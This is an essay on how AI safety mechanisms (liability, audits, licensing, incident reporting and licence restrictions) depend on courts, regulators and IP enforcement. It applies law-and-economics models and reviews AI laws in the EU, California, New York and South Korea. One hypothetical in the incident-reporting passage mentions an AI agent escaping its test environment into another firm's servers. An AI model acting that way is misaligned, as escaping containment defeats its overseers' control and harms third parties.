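# AI safety rules that depend on strong courts, regulators and intellectual property enforcement

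## The safety mechanisms and the institutions behind them

AI safety rules are the laws, permits, reporting duties and contract terms by which governments and companies try to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some bind the developer that builds a model, and others bind the deployer that uses it, such as a bank, hospital or police force. Nearly all of them depend on a working state, because somebody has to notice that a company broke the rule, somebody with authority has to rule on it, and the company then has to face a meaningful penalty. Legislators in a country with slow courts and few inspectors can't assume this will happen, as Danish legislators more or less can.

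*A People-Centered Justice Approach to Implementing AI Governance* (Edwards and Cram, 2026) points out that there is no internationally coordinated route to redress for AI harm, so an injured person has to go to a domestic court, regulator, tribunal or ombud office (a body that investigates complaints). It also cites an estimate that 5.1 billion people lack meaningful access to justice.

### Five mechanisms

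Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. If a hospital's diagnostic model misses tumours that a competent radiologist would have caught, the patients can sue the hospital or the developer for damages. Liability doesn't require anyone to approve the model in advance. The prospect of paying damages is supposed to make companies careful, so its effect depends heavily on whether companies that cause harm actually have to pay.

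In a third-party audit, an outsider checks a company's AI system. For example, an independent laboratory might test, before release, whether a chatbot will help a user make a nerve agent. The auditor usually has no power to punish anyone. A certificate matters only if it is accurate and if regulators or buyers turn away companies that lack one.

Licensing makes an activity illegal until the state permits it. For example, a law might forbid companies to train a model above a certain amount of computing power without a permit. Incident reporting is less demanding, since a company only has to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, such as an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own, such as sending payments) getting out of its test environment and into another firm's servers. A report doesn't fix the problem, so its value depends on what the authority does next and on what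 happens to companies that fail to report.

The fifth mechanism is private use restrictions, which developers write into their model licences and terms of service. For example, a developer might release a model on condition that nobody uses it for covert surveillance. (A model licence is a contract with users, not a state permit.) These terms rest on contract and intellectual property law. The user may copy or run the model only on the developer's conditions, and a user who ignores them breaches the contract, infringes copyright, or both. When the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also close the user's account. It cannot cut off access to an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

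### The enforcement chain

Each of these rules works only if four steps succeed in order: someone detects the breach, a body with power learns of it, that body decides, and the offender receives a penalty it cannot escape. This sequence is the enforcement chain, and the probability that it succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, given that the previous one did, the offender is penalized in about 24% of cases (0.7 to the fourth power). If the first three steps each succeed 95% of the time and the last only 5%, the offender is penalized in about 4% of cases, although the average success rate per step is slightly higher.

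An invented case shows where these safety mechanisms fail. In a country where civil suits take ten years, a consumer lender lets an AI agent collect overdue repayments directly from customers' bank accounts. The agent misreads a date field, treats 4,000 up-to-date loans as in default, and empties the customers' accounts, taking an average of $60 from each.

Detection is easy, since people notice missing money, but they can't see the cause because only the lender holds the agent's logs. If a model turned down good loan applicants instead, nobody might notice. Reporting is harder. Some customers complain to the lender, some to the police, and a few to the central bank. The law may also require the lender to report the incident, but an authority without inspectors cannot tell a lender that had no incidents from one that hid them.

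Each customer is owed $60, which is too little to pay for a lawyer, so most give up. Even if a legal aid group brings all 4,000 claims together and is certain to win, the lender won't have to pay the $240,000 it owes for ten years. If the court adds no interest and the lender's cost of capital is 12% a year, that debt is worth about $77,000 today, so the delay saves the lender about $163,000 compared with paying now. The lender can also offer each customer $15 to settle now, and those who need to buy food this month will probably accept.

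Plaintiffs who hold out for a judgment still have to collect the money. By year ten the lender may have moved its loans to a new company, leaving the defendant judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few reachable assets to pay for the harm. The foreign developer of the model has money but no assets in the country, so a court abroad would first have to recognise the judgment.

An audit or a permit suspension might have worked better, but the lender could interfere with either. An auditor who ran the agent on real loan records might have caught the date error, provided the lender, who chose and paid the auditor, let the finding stand. The central bank could suspend the lender's permit within a week, without any customer having to sue. But the lender could ask a judge to freeze the suspension during a long court case, or ask a friend in the ministry to intervene. Both are forms of subversion,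 which means avoiding a penalty through bribery, intimidation, political pressure or delay instead of complying.

The developer's terms of service might forbid unsupervised withdrawals. If the lender uses the model through the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access the same day without going to court. If the lender runs an open-weight copy, the developer would have to sue over a loss that other people suffered, and wait in the same ten-year queue.

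### What courts, regulators and IP offices contribute

Courts settle disputed claims for good, and the state enforces their rulings. They can order a company to hand over its logs, and they can freeze its accounts and sell its property. Every other institution depends on them too, since a regulator's fine has little effect if the company can spend eight years appealing it. Their weakness is that they can't act until someone brings a case. Edwards and Cram count legal aid providers and community paralegals among the institutions that AI governance needs, because they are often the ones who get a claim to court.

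A regulator can inspect, demand documents, grant and withdraw permits, and collect incident reports until a pattern shows, all without waiting for a victim. For AI, the regulator is usually an existing body given a new task. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Four in five of the bodies responsible held mandates older than general-purpose AI, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found. Where they lacked that power, the legislature itself had left a gap between detection and decision.

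Intellectual property offices examine and register patents and trade marks, and in some countries they record copyrights, which helps an owner prove title later. They do not generally look for infringers. Strong IP enforcement mostly means courts, customs officers and sometimes police who act on an owner's complaint, so a use restriction in a model licence depends on much the same judges as a claim for damages.

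The mechanisms therefore spread their demands differently:

| Mechanism | Who has to notice the breach | Who decides | What the offender stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The victim | A civil court | Damages |
| Third-party audit | The auditor | A regulator or a buyer | The certificate, and sales that depend on it |
| Licensing | An inspector, or anyone who asks to see the permit | A regulator, then a court on appeal | The right to operate |
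| Incident reporting | The company itself; failing that, a whistleblower or journalist | A regulator | A fine for silence |
| Use restrictions | The developer | The developer on its own servers, otherwise a court | Access to the model, or damages |

### Measuring the strength of enforcement

The World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025) scores 143 countries and jurisdictions from 0 to 1, using surveys of more than 215,000 members of the public and over 4,100 survey responses from legal practitioners and scholars. Denmark came first with 0.90. The United States was 27th with 0.68, India 86th with 0.49 and Kenya 102nd with 0.45. Each score averages eight factors, which average 44 sub-factors. Several sub-factors closely match the steps in enforcing a rule: whether the state enforces its regulations, whether it does so free of improper influence, whether people can afford civil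 justice, how long civil cases take, and whether anyone enforces the judgments.

Scores fell in 62% of countries in the 2026 edition, the ninth year running in which declines outnumbered gains, according to the World Justice Project's *Global Press Release 2026* (2026). The year before, civil justice had weakened in 68% of countries, including India. In its release on India, the World Justice Project (2025) attributed this to longer delays, less effective alternatives to court and more government interference.

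The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine existing surveys and expert ratings into six scores, including rule of law, regulatory quality and control of corruption, each with a margin of error. The Bank's *Doing Business* reports estimated how many days a standard commercial dispute would take from filing to payment. The Bank dropped the series in 2021 after finding irregularities in its data. V-Dem, a research project on democracy, rates how independently, predictably and equally officials enforce the law. Our World in Data publishes these scores in its *Rule of Law index*.

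Composite scores are a poor guide to whether an AI rule will work because they average the strength of different institutions, while a rule that depends on several of them can fail if one is weak. Cyprus ranked 30th in the world overall in 2025, with a score of 0.67, but 112th for delay in civil justice, with 0.29 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus moves up a place to 30th*, 2025). The World Justice Project (2025) ranks Kenya 82nd for civil justice, 99th for regulatory enforcement and 137th for absence of corruption, out of 143. Those ranks suggest that a rule relying on an official's honest signature would be less likely to work in Kenya than one relying on a lawsuit, a difference the overall score doesn't show.

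Small changes in a country's rule-of-law ranking mean little. According to LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026), New Zealand fell from fifth to seventh in 2026, but its score stayed at 0.83 to two decimal places.

The index also measures perceptions and experiences, so it matters whom the surveyors ask. Twelve of the 26 experts named for India in the 2025 edition list the technology company Hewlett Packard Enterprise as their employer, though other experts answered anonymously. The surveyors question experts every year but poll households only every few years. The World Justice Project collects data on informal justice, such as village or customary tribunals, but leaves it out of the scores because it is hard to compare between countries. That omission probably matters most where people avoid the formal courts.

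None of the 44 sub-factors covers intellectual property or a regulator's ability to evaluate an AI model. A country may police its food markets well and still have nobody who can interpret a model's test results. The World Justice Project seems to recognize the general problem, since its *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026) describes a separate assessment of environmental rule of law that is being tested in Thailand and the Philippines.

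### Two countries build the models

One could accept all this and still doubt that it matters much for AI safety. The most capable models come almost entirely from the United States and China. If a model's dangerous abilities develop during training, the courts that matter are those with power over the companies that train it, and the speed of a civil suit in Nairobi is irrelevant.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that "middle powers", states of some weight without a frontier developer, cannot steer American or Chinese AI development, and that the AI safety advocates who push them to try are damaging their own credibility in those states. His main example is the EU's AI Act. He concedes that the safety chapter of its code of practice is an effective tool, but he expects developers to enlist the US government to escape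 any duty that becomes really burdensome. He adds that rules with reach abroad work best when they attract little political attention, as with European data protection law, and AI now attracts a lot of it. He wants the advocates to help these states with deployment instead, through resilience against misuse, protection from economic upheaval and a sound national strategy. Leicht and Ball (2026) are more hopeful in *The Race Worth Winning*, arguing that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

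Leicht may well be right about leverage, but his conclusion makes local institutions matter more, even though part of his programme, such as defensive technology, needs budgets and engineers more than courts. A state that gives up on governing developers can govern only deployers, through its own inspectors and judges. The mapping by Schwab and colleagues suggests that most of these states are already in that position. Where duties apply, they fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Prohibitions target uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so the authorities mostly have to wait for harm. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers in the sample, but they rank 102nd and 120th in the 2025 rule of law index.

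AI models can cause harm outside the countries where they are developed. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, but people may produce it wherever the model is available, and both the victims and the people who misuse the model live in those places. With an open-weight copy, the person running it may be the only one any court can reach. Leicht thinks damage from misuse might appear earliest in middle powers, whose governments pay less attention to AI. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he says that countries without frontier models will by default bear all of the risk and get little of the benefit. He now wants middle powers to work together to build their own frontier models.

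Views differ on how much protection carries over when a model is sold from a strict country into a lax one. Schwab and colleagues summarise one view, that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full risk documentation only where the law demands it. But the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Both views can be true of different duties. A refusal trained into the model remains in every market unless someone with the weights trains it out, whereas companies need to provide a complaints desk or human review of decisions only where the law requires it. The objection from geography is therefore fairly strong for dangers that arise in the developer's own laboratory, but weak for the lender and its 4,000 customers.

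It also assumes that the countries where the developers are based enforce their own rules. A weak-enforcement jurisdiction is one where at least one link of the chain usually fails, regardless of what is written in law. It need not be poor. Cyprus, for example, is a member of the European Union. China, home to the other group of frontier developers, ranked 92nd in the 2025 index, below India. The United States' score fell 2.8% that year, one of the steeper declines of any country, and its civil justice ranked 37th, ten places below its overall rank (World Justice Project, 2025). *Why Effective AI Governance Depends on Strong Justice Systems*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, uses cases from Australia, the Netherlands and the United States to argue that AI rules will be added to legal systems already struggling to give people equal access to justice.

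## Theory: which rules survive when penalties can be escaped

Economists who study law enforcement usually start by assuming that people weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the expected penalty. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) calculates that penalty as the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. If a lender saves $10,000 by skipping the tests on its AI agent, and the authorities catch and fine one such lender in ten, the fine must exceed $100,000 for testing to pay.

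Convicting people costs money, because it takes police, inspectors and judges, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to convict very few of them and fine those few enormously. A 10% chance of losing $100,000 bothers such offenders as much as the certain loss of $10,000. Becker did not think this policy was always right. American crime data suggested that the likelihood of conviction deterred offenders more than the severity of the punishment did, and for offenders like that a tiny chance of a huge fine is usually not the best policy.

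The bigger a fine is, the less likely the state is to collect it, because some offenders don't have the money and others would rather spend some of it on getting the decision changed. This is a problem for states with few inspectors, which might otherwise rely on rare but very large fines.

### Defendants who cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. For this person, a judgment for $100,000 is no worse than one for $30,000, since either takes everything. Companies have the same problem. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely. Insurance doesn't automatically help, because the person with $30,000 may sensibly decide not to buy it. Seven tenths of the premium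 for full cover would pay for losses that they would never have had to bear.

Many victims also never sue. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) combines this problem with firms' limited assets in one formula. An accident causes society harm h, but the firm expects to lose only q × min(h, y), where q is the probability that victims sue and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets, y.

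Take a start-up with $1 million in assets whose AI agent could do $10 million of damage, in a country where victims sue 30% of the time. The start-up expects an accident to cost it $300,000, which is 3% of the harm. A safeguard that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, but the start-up has no reason to pay more than $3,000 for it.

The effect of limited assets also depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that a lack of assets is less of a problem under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability and so gains more from taking it. Later work makes this less certain. Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than cash. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that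 when care costs money, strict liability can produce more of it, because a firm that would lose everything after an accident anyway has less reason to save its cash. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish defendants who can't pay from victims who don't sue, and describe a case in which negligence may be worse than strict liability, equally good, or better. Since most care in AI consists of paying for tests, engineers and monitoring, it would be unwise to count on negligence law to make up for firms' lack of assets.

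The alternative is regulation, which requires the precaution in advance. In Shavell's model, the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for everybody, which is too strict for safe firms and too lax for dangerous ones. Liability avoids this because each firm uses what it knows about its own risks. Liability alone is therefore best if victims always sue and firms can always pay. If suits or full payment are somewhat less certain, Shavell recommends using both, with a lower standard than regulation would need on its own. If the chance of a suit (q) or the firm's assets (y) are very low, he recommends regulation alone, because liability adds nothing. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) also considers administrative costs.

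In countries with slow and expensive courts, where q is low, the argument for regulating AI is strong if firms meet the regulatory standard. Shavell assumes they do, as a condition of doing business, but that assumption is doubtful in a country where inspectors take bribes.

### The Glaeser–Shleifer model

*The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) drops that assumption and tries to explain why the United States handed much of the control of business from courts to regulators between 1887 and 1917. Before then, people injured by railways and factories sued companies that had better lawyers, could drag cases out for years, and often bribed judges and juries. The families of workers who died in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and around 40% got nothing. Shavell's theory suggests that the country should instead have moved towards liability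 in this period, because companies were getting richer and could pay more of the damages they owed.

In the model, a firm of scale S can take a precaution that costs C per unit of output. The precaution lowers the probability of an accident from P1 to P2. An accident causes harm D per unit of output. If the precaution is missing, a regulator who checks for it finds out with probability p.

The firm can also spend an amount X on subversion, to make a judge or regulator back down. X is high where officials care about enforcing the law and are hard to pressure. X does not depend on the firm's size.

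Each type of rule needs a fine of at least a certain size, F, to make firms careful:

- Regulation fines a firm for lacking the precaution, whether or not an accident happens. A careless firm expects to pay p × F, and the precaution costs it S × C, so the fine must be at least C/p per unit of output.
- Negligence fines a careless firm only after an accident. It expects to pay P1 × F, and a careful firm pays nothing, so the minimum is C/P1.
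- Strict liability fines any firm that has an accident. Careful firms sometimes have accidents too, so the precaution saves only (P1 − P2) × F, and the minimum rises to C/(P1 − P2).

If the fine is larger than X, the cost of subversion, the firm pays X and ignores the rule. A rule can therefore work only if X/S, that cost per unit of output, is above the rule's minimum. Glaeser and Shleifer make the same point in answer to Becker, arguing that raising the fine to make up for a low chance of conviction only gives companies a stronger reason to subvert the courts.

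### A worked example

Let the precaution cost 1 per unit, and let it halve the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Inspectors discover a missing precaution half the time. The minimum fines per unit are then 2 for regulation (1/0.5), 50 for negligence (1/0.02) and 100 for strict liability (1/0.01). Now suppose it costs 600 to subvert justice, and let the firm grow:

| Scale of firm (S) | X/S | Minimum total fine, regulation | Minimum total fine, negligence | Minimum total fine, strict liability | Rules that work |
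|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 20 | 500 | 1,000 | Regulation and negligence |
| 100 | 6 | 200 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Regulation |
| 400 | 1.5 | 800 | 20,000 | 40,000 | None |

Strict liability works only for firms smaller than 6. The top and bottom rows differ only in firm size, and officials are equally honest in both. The larger firm in the bottom row faces bigger fines, but the price of avoiding them is the same.

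Glaeser and Shleifer think this is roughly what happened in America. A large though incomplete survey in 1832 found only 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000. By 1917, 278 companies had more than $20 million. AI companies can grow much faster because they don't have to lay track or build mills. The lender whose agent emptied 4,000 accounts could use the same agent on 4 million within weeks, and buying a favorable ruling might cost no more than before.

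A rule that works may still not be worth having, because in the model the precaution is useless for some firms and the regulator can't tell which ones. If a law required every company that uses AI to test its model for help with making nerve agents, a company whose model only reads invoices would be wasting its money. If π is the share of such firms, regulation is better than doing nothing only if D is greater than C/[(1 − π)(P1 − P2)]. In the example, the harm per unit has to exceed 100 if the precaution helps every firm, 125 if it is useless for a fifth of them, and 1,000 if it is useless for nine tenths. Liability forces less of this waste on firms, so Glaeser and Shleifer prefer it wherever subversion is expensive enough for liability to work.

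When X/S is below the threshold for regulation, they recommend having no rule, because the harm happens either way and a rule would add bribery and intimidation. Their example is the anti-monopoly commission that Russia set up in 1992 under pressure from Western donors. The commission was too weak to control the big industrial enterprises, so it made lists of small firms, such as bakeries, that might have local market power, and the owners often had to pay bribes to get off them. A weak AI regulator could easily end up the same way, fining local start-ups over paperwork while the largest deployers ignore it.

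That advice makes sense only if nothing can change X or S. Glaeser and Shleifer admit that laws can make justice harder to subvert, and they read several American reforms of the period as attempts to do this. Civil service reform weakened the political machines through which companies chose judges, and antitrust law broke up some of the largest firms. A government can also collect the money in advance, for example as a deposit, so the company gains much less from delay.

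The size of the gap between regulation and the courts depends on when a firm pays for subversion. Glaeser and Shleifer describe a firm that builds up its influence before any accident happens, but they compare X, the cost of subversion, with the full fine, which is the right comparison for a firm already facing one. A firm that had to pay for influence every year, whether or not it got into trouble, would compare X with the ordinary cost of obeying the rule. In the example, the thresholds would then drop to 1 for both regulation and negligence and 2 for strict liability, provided the state could set fines as high as it needed. Regulation would no longer have any advantage over negligence, and a large enough firm would still subvert all three rules.

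The model also leaves out bargaining. A corrupt judge who knew what a case was worth would charge a large company more, so X would grow with S. Glaeser and Shleifer say the model describes intimidation and legal tactics better than bribery. It therefore fits a company that fights each penalty with lawyers and phone calls much better than one that keeps a minister on its payroll.

### How visible AI precautions are

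Regulation does well in the example because inspectors discover a missing precaution much more often than accidents happen. Glaeser and Shleifer simply assume that the probability of discovery, p, is greater than the probability of an accident, P1. The minimum fines differ by the same ratio, so with p at 0.5 and P1 at 0.02, the fine needed under regulation is 1/25 of the fine needed under negligence.

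If p falls to 0.01, regulation needs a fine of 100 per unit, the same as strict liability and twice the 50 needed under negligence. A firm of scale 10, with an X/S of 60, would then submit to a negligence suit but subvert the regulator.

Glaeser and Shleifer defend the assumption by pointing out that governments can choose what to require. They can require safety equipment or warning labels, which inspectors can easily see and workers or customers can report missing. Some AI precautions are similarly easy to check. Bank records would show whether the lender's agent had stayed within a daily withdrawal limit, and any customer could tell whether the lender had disclosed that it uses an agent.

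Other precautions are much harder to check. To find out whether the lender tested its agent properly, or whether a developer removed dangerous material from its training data, an inspector has to rely largely on documents the company wrote, and needs the skill to notice what is missing from them. If a country has only a handful of inspectors, p could well be as low as 0.01 for such precautions.

That doesn't necessarily make courts the better choice, because victims may not always sue. In the model, every accident leads to a fine unless the firm subverts the decision. If only a share q of accidents leads to lawsuits, as in Shavell's model, the threshold for negligence rises from C/P1 to C/(q × P1). Suppose one accident in ten leads to a lawsuit. Negligence then needs a fine of 500 per unit and strict liability needs 1,000. Regulation needs only 100, so it again does better, even though inspectors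 miss 99 violations out of 100. The useful comparison is between the chance that inspectors find a missing precaution and the chance that it causes an accident that leads to a lawsuit. Loan applicants whom a model wrongly rejects will seldom sue, so even a weak inspectorate may do better than the courts. Courts may do better when harm is frequent and obvious and a legal aid group is ready to sue.

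The assumption is easiest to satisfy for rare disasters. If careless developers cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 cases, a regulator who catches 1% of violations still finds them a hundred times as often as accidents reveal them. Posner (2009), in *Regulation (Agencies) Versus Litigation (Courts)*, also favours prevention when an activity could cause catastrophic harm, partly because whoever causes it is unlikely to be able to pay. He contrasts new medicines, which can hurt millions of people if they are bad and which a regulator can test before sale, with medical treatment, which is left mostly to malpractice suits because nobody could approve every procedure.

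Releasing an AI model is more like selling a drug, and using one in a particular hospital or bank is more like practising medicine. This is a problem for countries that can govern only deployers, because model release, which suits approval in advance, mostly happens abroad. Deployment at home is the kind of activity that Posner would leave largely to the courts, which may not work in those countries.

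### Precise rules for officials without expertise

An official who has to decide whether a lender took "appropriate measures" to control its AI agent needs to understand the agent. The official can also give either answer, and outsiders will find it hard to prove that a bribe was paid. If the rule instead requires the lender to hold a certificate, the official only has to check for one. This is a bright-line rule, meaning that anyone can see a breach without judgement or expertise. In the model, such a rule raises p. It probably also raises X, because an official who ignores a missing certificate takes a greater risk of exposure.

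Posner, then a federal appeals judge, thought such rules especially attractive where judges are prone to incompetence and corruption. He had argued in 1998 that modernizing countries may do better to adopt fairly precise rules than to spend heavily on improving their judges, and that if the economy then grows, it can pay for more ambitious reforms later.

In *Toward A Theory of Legal Reform*, Hay, Shleifer and Vishny (1996) used Russia as their example and wanted businesses there to rely on the law instead of the mafia. They proposed rules that would let even very imperfect courts verify a violation and know how to respond. In *Rules versus Standards in Developing Countries*, Schäfer (2019) argued that precise rules have additional advantages in poor countries over standards, which are open-ended duties such as "take reasonable care".

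Precise rules can help courts as well as inspectors. *Efficient Regulation* (Shleifer, 2010) suggests that with a safety regulation, a judge can check whether a factory had the required number of fire exits and whether the workers wore helmets, instead of hearing opposing paid experts argue about whether it was safe. If the AI lender's customers sued under a rule that no agent may withdraw more than a fixed sum without a human's approval, the court could check the bank records instead of resolving a technical dispute about date fields.

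Officials still decide when to apply a precise rule and to whom. *Shleifer's Failure* (Klick 2013), a very critical review of a book of Shleifer's papers, gives the example of speed limits, which are about as clear as rules get. Michael Makowsky and Thomas Stratmann found that American traffic police were more likely to fine drivers from out of town, especially when budgets were tight. An AI regulator could similarly demand certificates from foreign companies and opposition newspapers but not from the president's relatives. Unlike with speeding, though, outsiders could see who had no certificate.

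The more serious drawback is that an easily visible precaution may do little good. Suppose the precaution in the example can be replaced by one that inspectors always notice but reduces the chance of an accident only from 2% to 1.8%. The harm per unit would then have to exceed 500, not 100, to justify the rule, even if every firm benefited from the precaution. Posner adds that rules leave out facts whose importance nobody recognized when the rules were written. People then press for exceptions, and once there are enough exceptions, somebody has to exercise judgement again.

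This matters more in a field that changes quickly. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given dangerous ability. If the computing-power threshold for a training permit only just covers that ability today, in three years developers could achieve the ability with an eighth of the computing power and no permit. The government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would require permits for more and more harmless projects, which increases π and weakens the case for regulating at all. It would also need experts to work out the new threshold every year, and a shortage of experts was a large part of the reason for choosing a simple rule.

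The literature on precise rules deals mostly with subjects more settled than AI. Schäfer writes about the state's power to take private property. Hay and colleagues recommend that rules accommodate existing business practice, which is sensible for trade credit but hard to do when companies have been using AI agents for only a year or two. A precise list of forbidden techniques would need constant revision, so precision is probably safest for the parts of AI governance that change slowly, such as who is legally responsible for a system, whether it has a permit, how long the company keeps logs, and whether a human has to approve a payment.

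### Captured regulators

The most common objection is that companies can corrupt regulators as easily as judges. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation to keep out competitors and raise prices. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a *Public Choice* article replying to Shleifer, argues that bias and subversion affect both courts and regulators, so neither is better in general. It matters more whether power is centralized and whether anyone can contest a decision than whether the body is a court or an agency.

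Klick similarly argues that regulators are civil servants with weak incentives, and that some of them hope for jobs in the industry they oversee. Posner thinks agencies face far more pressure from interest groups than American federal courts do. Shleifer concedes that an industry may capture its regulator much more than it could capture judges, who have no long-term relationship with particular firms.

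In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, subverting a regulator costs a company as much as subverting a court. Regulation does better because it needs smaller fines, which companies have less reason to fight. Klick understates the case for regulation by summarizing the model as saying that regulation is preferable if courts are cheaper to subvert than regulators. In the worked example, regulation would still work against companies as large as negligence liability could handle even if subverting a regulator cost only a twenty-fifth as much as subverting a court. An AI regulator could therefore be considerably more corrupt than the local judges and still be the better choice, as long as it looks for precautions that are easy to see.

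This answer is weaker if companies act together. In the example, a firm of scale 10 would obey the regulator if it acted alone. But if 50 such firms share the cost of capturing the agency, their combined scale is 500 and X/S falls to 1.2, below the threshold of 2. The captured agency then protects all of them, whereas a company that bribes one judge may face a different judge in its next case. This is a good reason to take the distinction between centralized and decentralized power seriously, and to let more than one body act on a violation.

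A company can also appeal an agency's decision to the courts, so it can put pressure on whichever of the two is easier to subvert. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that courts are harder to corrupt when a powerful agency brings the case than when an individual victim does. That seems plausible for a central bank, but much less so for a new AI office with six staff.

The evidence on whether regulators do better than courts is thin. Glaeser and Shleifer compare Poland and the Czech Republic in the 1990s. Poland adopted strict securities rules and set up an independent commission to enforce them, while the Czech government left the matter mostly to the courts. The Czech market collapsed amid widespread fraud, and the Polish one grew quickly. But the two countries differed in other ways, and Klick dismisses such cross-country comparisons as nearly worthless for establishing causation.

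Klick's research with Eric Helland on American insurance found no sign that regulation replaces class actions. This is little guide to countries with weak courts, because in the model regulation has the advantage only where companies can subvert lawsuits. Shleifer also cites a study of 85 countries that he took part in. It found little evidence that rules on starting a business improve efficiency, and more evidence that they are associated with corruption and poor government. This is a reason not to require AI permits in countries where officials already sell other permits, though the study has the same weakness as the comparison of Poland and the Czech Republic.

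Companies may also prevent a strong regulator from being created. Glaeser and Shleifer believe that policy eventually moves towards whatever form of enforcement is efficient, as they think it did in America. *After the Big Bang* (2004) is more pessimistic about post-communist countries. It quotes Bernard Black and colleagues on Russia, where company managers and kleptocrats opposed a strong securities commission, and "what they didn't want, they didn't get".

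## What AI laws assume, clause by clause

Few AI laws list the institutions they need, but readers can infer most of them from the operative clauses, which set out who must act, whom they must tell and what penalties they face if they don't. The laws of the European Union, California and South Korea already apply, at least in part. New York's takes effect in January 2027. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have only bills, and a Senate committee has just advised dropping Kenya's.

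### The European Union

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build on them. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model adversarially, reduce the risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

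This assumes that the AI Office employs people who can tell a serious adversarial test from a token one. It also relies on developers to calculate how much computing power they use and notify the Commission when they pass the threshold. A code of practice explains what Article 55 means, but as Schwab and colleagues point out, it binds only the companies that sign it, and Europe has no formal technical standard for these models yet. If a company doesn't sign, the AI Office would have to argue from the article's very general wording.

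Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. The developer must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, usually within 15 days, but within ten if someone died and within two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Each of the 27 member states therefore needs an authority that can investigate an AI failure.

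High-risk systems also have to pass a conformity assessment before sale. For most of them, including those used for hiring and credit scoring, the developer checks its own system and signs a declaration. Outside assessors mainly check some biometric systems and products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside assessment. The first independent person to examine a hiring system may well be an official investigating a complaint.

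In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus regulation. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that the amendment postponed the duties for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but that the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026. European Parliament Research, in *AI Act*, expects the law to take full effect in 2028. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before the end of 2027.

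Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they only gave the EU more time. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. If rich countries with experienced civil services could not get ready in two years, a poorer country that copies the Act should expect to take much longer.

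One of the amendments could help small states. Schwab and colleagues note that a defined class of developers now reports incidents directly to the AI Office rather than to national authorities, and that the AI Office will assess some systems built on general-purpose models before they go on sale. For those companies, the law now depends on one competent office instead of 27.

### California and New York

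California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less of officials. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations must publish their own safety frameworks, and the state attorney general can sue a company that doesn't follow its framework. The judge only has to decide whether the company did what it promised, not what safe development is. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

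SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days to California's Office of Emergency Services, an agency better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. The deadline is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law provides for no routine inspections, so the state would probably learn of a concealed breach from an employee. Companies may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

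Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. After amendments it resembles California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office to handle these reports inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires a permit to train or release a model, though some bills in Congress would require one.

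Both laws are about catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They would not help the lender's 4,000 customers. They also rely on the defendant being solvent and within reach of the court, which is a safe assumption in California. A country that copied SB 53 word for word would get a right to sue companies whose staff, money and servers are all abroad.

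### South Korea

South Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in the country whom the science ministry can summon. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry has promised companies at least a year's grace before it imposes any.

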